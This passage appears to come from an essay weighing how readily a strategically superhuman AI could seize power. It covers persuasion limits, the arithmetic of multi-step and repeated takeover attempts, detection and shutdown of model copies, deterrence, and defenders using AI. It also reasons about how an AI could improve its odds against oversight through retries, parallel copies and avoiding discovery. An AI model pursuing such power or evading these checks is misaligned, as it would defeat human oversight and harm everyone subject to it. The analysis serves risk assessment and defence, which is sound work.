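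American chief executives may be more unusual in cognitive ability. Marginal Revolution's *How smart are CEOs anyway?* (2015) reports that 37.5% to 41% of Fortune 500 chief executives had attended an elite school and so were probably in the top 1% for cognitive ability. Admission can also reflect family money, so attendance is a rougher measure of ability than a test that nearly every young man in the country had to take.

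The Swedish figures are also compatible with large returns to intelligence. About 17% of large-company chief executives were in the top 4% on the cognitive tests, so a man in that group was about five times as likely as other men to get such a job. The tests gave everyone in the top 4% the same score, so we can't tell from them whether men in the top 0.1% were even more likely to become chief executives. The top 0.1% is so small that it would fill only 5% of the jobs even if its members were 50 times as likely as the average man to get one.

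Selecting on several traits also lowers the average for each. Suppose a company picks the top one in 1,000 candidates by adding up their scores on ten unrelated, equally important traits, one of which is intelligence. Those it picks will average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, compared with 3.4 if it selected on intelligence alone. This happens even though extra intelligence raises every candidate's total by the same amount, however intelligent they already are.

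Adams and colleagues found that the traits explained little of the difference in how chief executives ran their companies. Selection could hide part of the effect here too, because someone who got the job despite an ordinary test score was probably unusually strong in other ways.

So intelligence may still help at the top, but the scores show that it isn't enough on its own, which matters for an AI that is very good at analysis but bad at winning trust. But designers may be able to train an AI to be good at several of these traits at once, rather than having to search a population for the rare person who has them all. If so, the averages of human leaders are a poor guide to how well that AI would do.

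### Gaining power without a detailed forecast

Some stories about AI takeover require impossible foresight. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends in catastrophe. Chaos would make such a plan fail at some point, however intelligent the planner. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* is equally sceptical of a plan in which an AI starts a civil war in Brazil by throwing cupcakes at a puppy.

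However, *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that if chaos alone could stop an AI from planning, it would stop humans too. People can plan because much of the world is regular enough to predict, so an AI's advantage would depend on how much predictable structure people have not yet found.

An agent can also pursue resources that are useful whatever happens, such as money, computing power, knowledge and allies. Suppose an AI-run company starts with 1% of a rival institution's resources, and the institution grows by 5% a year. If the company grows by 10% a year, it needs about 99 years to catch up. At 50% a year it needs about 13 years, and at 100% about seven. The company has to keep finding profitable things to do, but it doesn't have to predict any particular election or invention. However, rivals can copy its methods, and a government that sees it growing can tax it,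 regulate it or break it up.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) distinguishes this gradual route from a rapid one, in which an AI quickly gains overwhelming technology or improves itself. On the gradual route, AI systems end up in control because they are better than people at acquiring power and resources. Grace doubts that AI systems will necessarily seek power. Employers often prefer people who follow rules over people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and they might prefer the same in an AI. An AI system could run a shop well without looking for ways to control the government.

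An AI that wanted power could avoid long plans where it had no advantage. It might build a valuable product, see what happened, and then decide what to do with the money. This possibility weakens Barak and Edelman's case, because they expect AI to be very strong at the engineering it would take. They reply in effect that people would have the same engineering tools. A reader of their essay also objects that they have to show there is no kind of strategy at which an AI is much better than people, since the AI has to find only one.

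Small advantages can make a large difference in business. Nintil quotes the writer Gwern's example of a shipping company that removes the last 1% or 2% of inefficiency from its routes. If the company keeps $3 of every $100 in sales as profit, cutting its costs by 1.5% raises that to almost $4.50, an increase of nearly half. Its customers might never notice the change.

### What "strategically superhuman" means

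A program can be far better than people at Stratego or chess without being able to threaten anyone, so some discussions of AI risk use the term "strategically superhuman" for an AI agent that is better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Such an agent would have to surpass the skills of leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen, both in thinking of plans and in carrying them out.

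Strategic power in this sense depends on the agent's situation. A brilliant AI in a sealed simulation has none, and one running on a laptop counts as strategically superhuman only if it has enough resources to compete with the best human organisations. Nintil makes a similar point by imagining an advanced AI in seventeenth-century London, where it would have no internet to act through.

The standard also rises as people get better tools. If AI makes a ministry's staff twice as effective, an agent has to be better than that improved ministry to count as strategically superhuman. In principle, AI could become much more capable every year without ever meeting that standard, provided that people's own use of AI kept pace.

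Nintil describes an agent that might be able to outmanoeuvre human institutions reliably. Large companies waste much of their effort on meetings, hiring and layers of management. The agent would be like a version of Google in which everyone could share thoughts directly, remember everything and think 100 times as fast. According to Nintil, such a company could threaten humanity, given enough time, even if it made no radical scientific discoveries and was no more persuasive than the best human con artist.

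Thinking faster would help an AI less with work that involves a lot of waiting. If thinking takes up 10% of a project's time, and waiting for construction, deliveries and other people's replies takes up the rest, thinking 100 times as fast would shorten the project by only about 10%. The gain would be much larger in programming or financial trading, where an agent has less to wait for.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, go further than Barak and Edelman. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion, especially when those people work in teams with simple automated tools. The best AI systems forecast about as well as superforecasters, which fits that part of the prediction so far.

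### The limits of persuasion

Intelligence can help with persuasion, because part of persuading someone is working out what they want. Barak and Edelman give an intuitive reason for doubt, noting that intelligence is of limited help in getting a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy. But people often do get the bone, usually by offering the dog something it likes better.

How far skill at persuasion helps probably depends on what the persuader is asking for. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that was better than any doctor at getting smokers to quit would not refute it, because quitting is good for the smokers. Persuading an official to hand over a password is a different task, and the official has been told to expect tricks.

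A persuader who has to stay hidden also has fewer chances to make a case. Suppose someone sets up a chatbot to turn its users against an economic policy without their noticing. The chatbot has to wait for the subject to come up, and if it argues too hard, users may realise what it is doing.

An AI that argues openly can make its whole case at once, but it gives its opponents a chance to answer, and they can use equally persuasive AI.

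Persuasion also depends on what the audience already believes. Nintil argues that Hitler's oratory worked partly because he shared the national humiliation he exploited. Even the most gifted speaker could not have convinced Germans of that time that only paperclips were worth making.

Institutions can make persuasion less effective by requiring several people to agree. Suppose a human con artist can persuade one official in ten to approve a harmful request, and an AI can persuade three in ten. If three officials have to approve it independently, the con artist succeeds 0.1% of the time and the AI 2.7%. The AI's advantage grows from threefold to 27-fold, but the AI fails 97% of the time. The protection is much weaker if two officials follow the third, or if all three ask the same AI for advice.

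### Plans that need several successes

The same arithmetic applies to any plan in which every step has to work. Suppose a plan has five steps, and success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the others. An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the plan 33% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the plan 77% of the time.

| Chance of success at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
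|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Greater skill therefore matters more in longer plans. Raising the chance of success at each step from 80% to 95% slightly more than doubles the success rate of a five-step plan, but multiplies that of a 20-step plan by about 30. If an AI could reach 99% at every step, its plans would rarely fail through bad luck.

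Beating a capable opponent several times in a row is hard, even for a much stronger player. Ataraxos is far better at Stratego than any human, yet it won only 15 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer. At that rate, a plan that required it to win five games in a row would work about 24% of the time.

If an agent with an 80% chance of success at each step can retry each failed step once, its chance at each step rises to 96%, and its chance of completing a five-step plan rises from 33% to 82%. An institution can remove much of this benefit by investigating the first failure before it allows another try. It can also add an independent check, which works like an extra step. If the agent gets past the check 80% of the time, the plan's chance of success without retries falls from 33% to 26%.

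### Repeated attempts and what institutions can change

A low chance of success per attempt is not very reassuring if the agent can keep trying. An agent that makes twenty independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A persistent agent could therefore be likely to succeed eventually, even if luck decided most individual attempts.

Now suppose each failure also has an even chance of ending the series, because people discover what happened and stop the agent. If p is the chance of success per attempt and s is the chance that a failure ends the series, then with no limit on the number of attempts:

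chance of eventual success = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × s)

With p = 0.05 and s = 0.5, this comes to about 10%. The table keeps the limit of 20 attempts and varies how often a failure ends the series.

| Chance that a failure ends the series | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 6% |

Even unreliable detection helps a great deal. If each failure carried a one-in-four chance of the agent being caught and stopped, its overall chance of success would fall from 64% to 17%. Without detection, better defences that halved its chance of success per attempt would lower the overall chance only to 40%, and limiting it to five attempts would lower it to 23%.

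Detection helps only if people act on it. In a comment on Knight Lee's *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* (2024), Seth Herd writes that a bungled early takeover attempt might alert people enough to prevent another, but considers this moderately unlikely. A company may treat the failed attempt as an ordinary fault, restart the system and lose the chance to prevent further attempts.

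Whether an agent makes an attempt also depends on what it would lose by failing. An attempt with a 5% chance of success is worthwhile only if the gain from success is more than 19 times the loss from failure. Barak and Edelman think that AI safety research has neglected this kind of deterrence, along with prevention, because researchers assume that AI will be too powerful for either to work. But deterrence requires the agent to have something to lose. An AI that expects its operators to replace it next month, whatever it does, may have little reason to hold back.

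For prevention, Barak and Edelman suggest using AI to write software with a mathematical proof that it meets its security requirements. This would protect against human criminals too, so it would be useful even if no AI ever tried to take control. But such a proof covers only what its model of the system includes, so it can't rule out a hardware fault or a careless employee.

Even when an attempt succeeds, institutions can sometimes recover. Suppose an agent gains control of part of an organisation, and each month there is a 20% chance that someone discovers and reverses this. The agent has a 33% chance of still being in control after five months and a 7% chance after a year. Backups, audits and elections give people chances to undo mistakes, but they don't help against irreversible harm, which an agent needs to succeed only once to cause.

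The 64% figure also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that the defences have a 50% chance of containing a weakness. If they do, each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and if they don't, every attempt fails. The first attempt still has a 5% chance of success, but the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts falls to 44%. But an agent that learns from its failures might do better on each new attempt, which would raise the figure.

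Nintil concludes that the odds in a conflict between people and AI are not fixed, and that making society more resilient may be easier than making every AI share human goals. Resilience would help even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted, because some owners might use it to gain power over everyone else.

### Many copies and defenders with AI

Unlike a human strategist, an AI model can be copied, and a company can run many copies at once. Barak and Edelman argue that since the invention of language, humanity's achievements have depended less on individual brilliance than on people's ability to combine their knowledge. They say Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he had more earlier work to build on. Copies of an AI might combine their knowledge more easily than people do. According to Nintil, there is little difference for many purposes between one agent and a group whose members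 all want the same thing.

Copies of an AI can act at the same time, so stopping one after it fails does not stop the others. If 20 copies make independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is again 64%. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If all 20 follow the same plan and would succeed or fail together, the chance is 5%, the same as for a single attempt.

Running more copies also increases the risk of discovery. If each of 20 copies independently has a 5% chance of giving the plan away, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. Catching one copy stops the others only if the institution responds by suspending them all, so it matters a great deal whether operators can halt a widely used model quickly and what else would stop working if they did.

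Defenders with similar AI could remove much of an agent's advantage. A commenter on *The bullseye framework* argues that the chance of a rogue agent, human or AI, taking over the world depends mostly on how capable it is compared with other agents, not on its absolute capability. In the Elo system, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 0.91. If the opponent's tools reduce the lead to 100 points, the expected score falls to 0.64, even though the stronger player is as good as before. Similarly, an edge in financial markets shrinks as other traders acquire it.

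An attacker with the same tools as an institution can still have the advantage, because it may need to find only one weakness. If an institution has 100 separate systems and each has a 99% chance of withstanding an attack, all of them hold only 37% of the time. If AI raises each system's chance to 99.9%, all of them hold 90% of the time. Institutions can also layer their defences so that an attacker has to get through several in a row.

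Defenders also have to tell their AI what to protect against. This is fairly easy for known kinds of software flaws, which engineers can describe and test for. It is much harder for attempts to gain political influence, because lobbying, advertising and making friends are all legal. Institutions may also adopt new tools more slowly than their opponents do.

Barak and Edelman's comparison also assumes that people can rely on their AI tools. If a government's defensive AI is a copy of the system it is defending against, it may be equally capable but have the same blind spots, or even the same goals. A slightly weaker tool from a different developer might provide a better defence.
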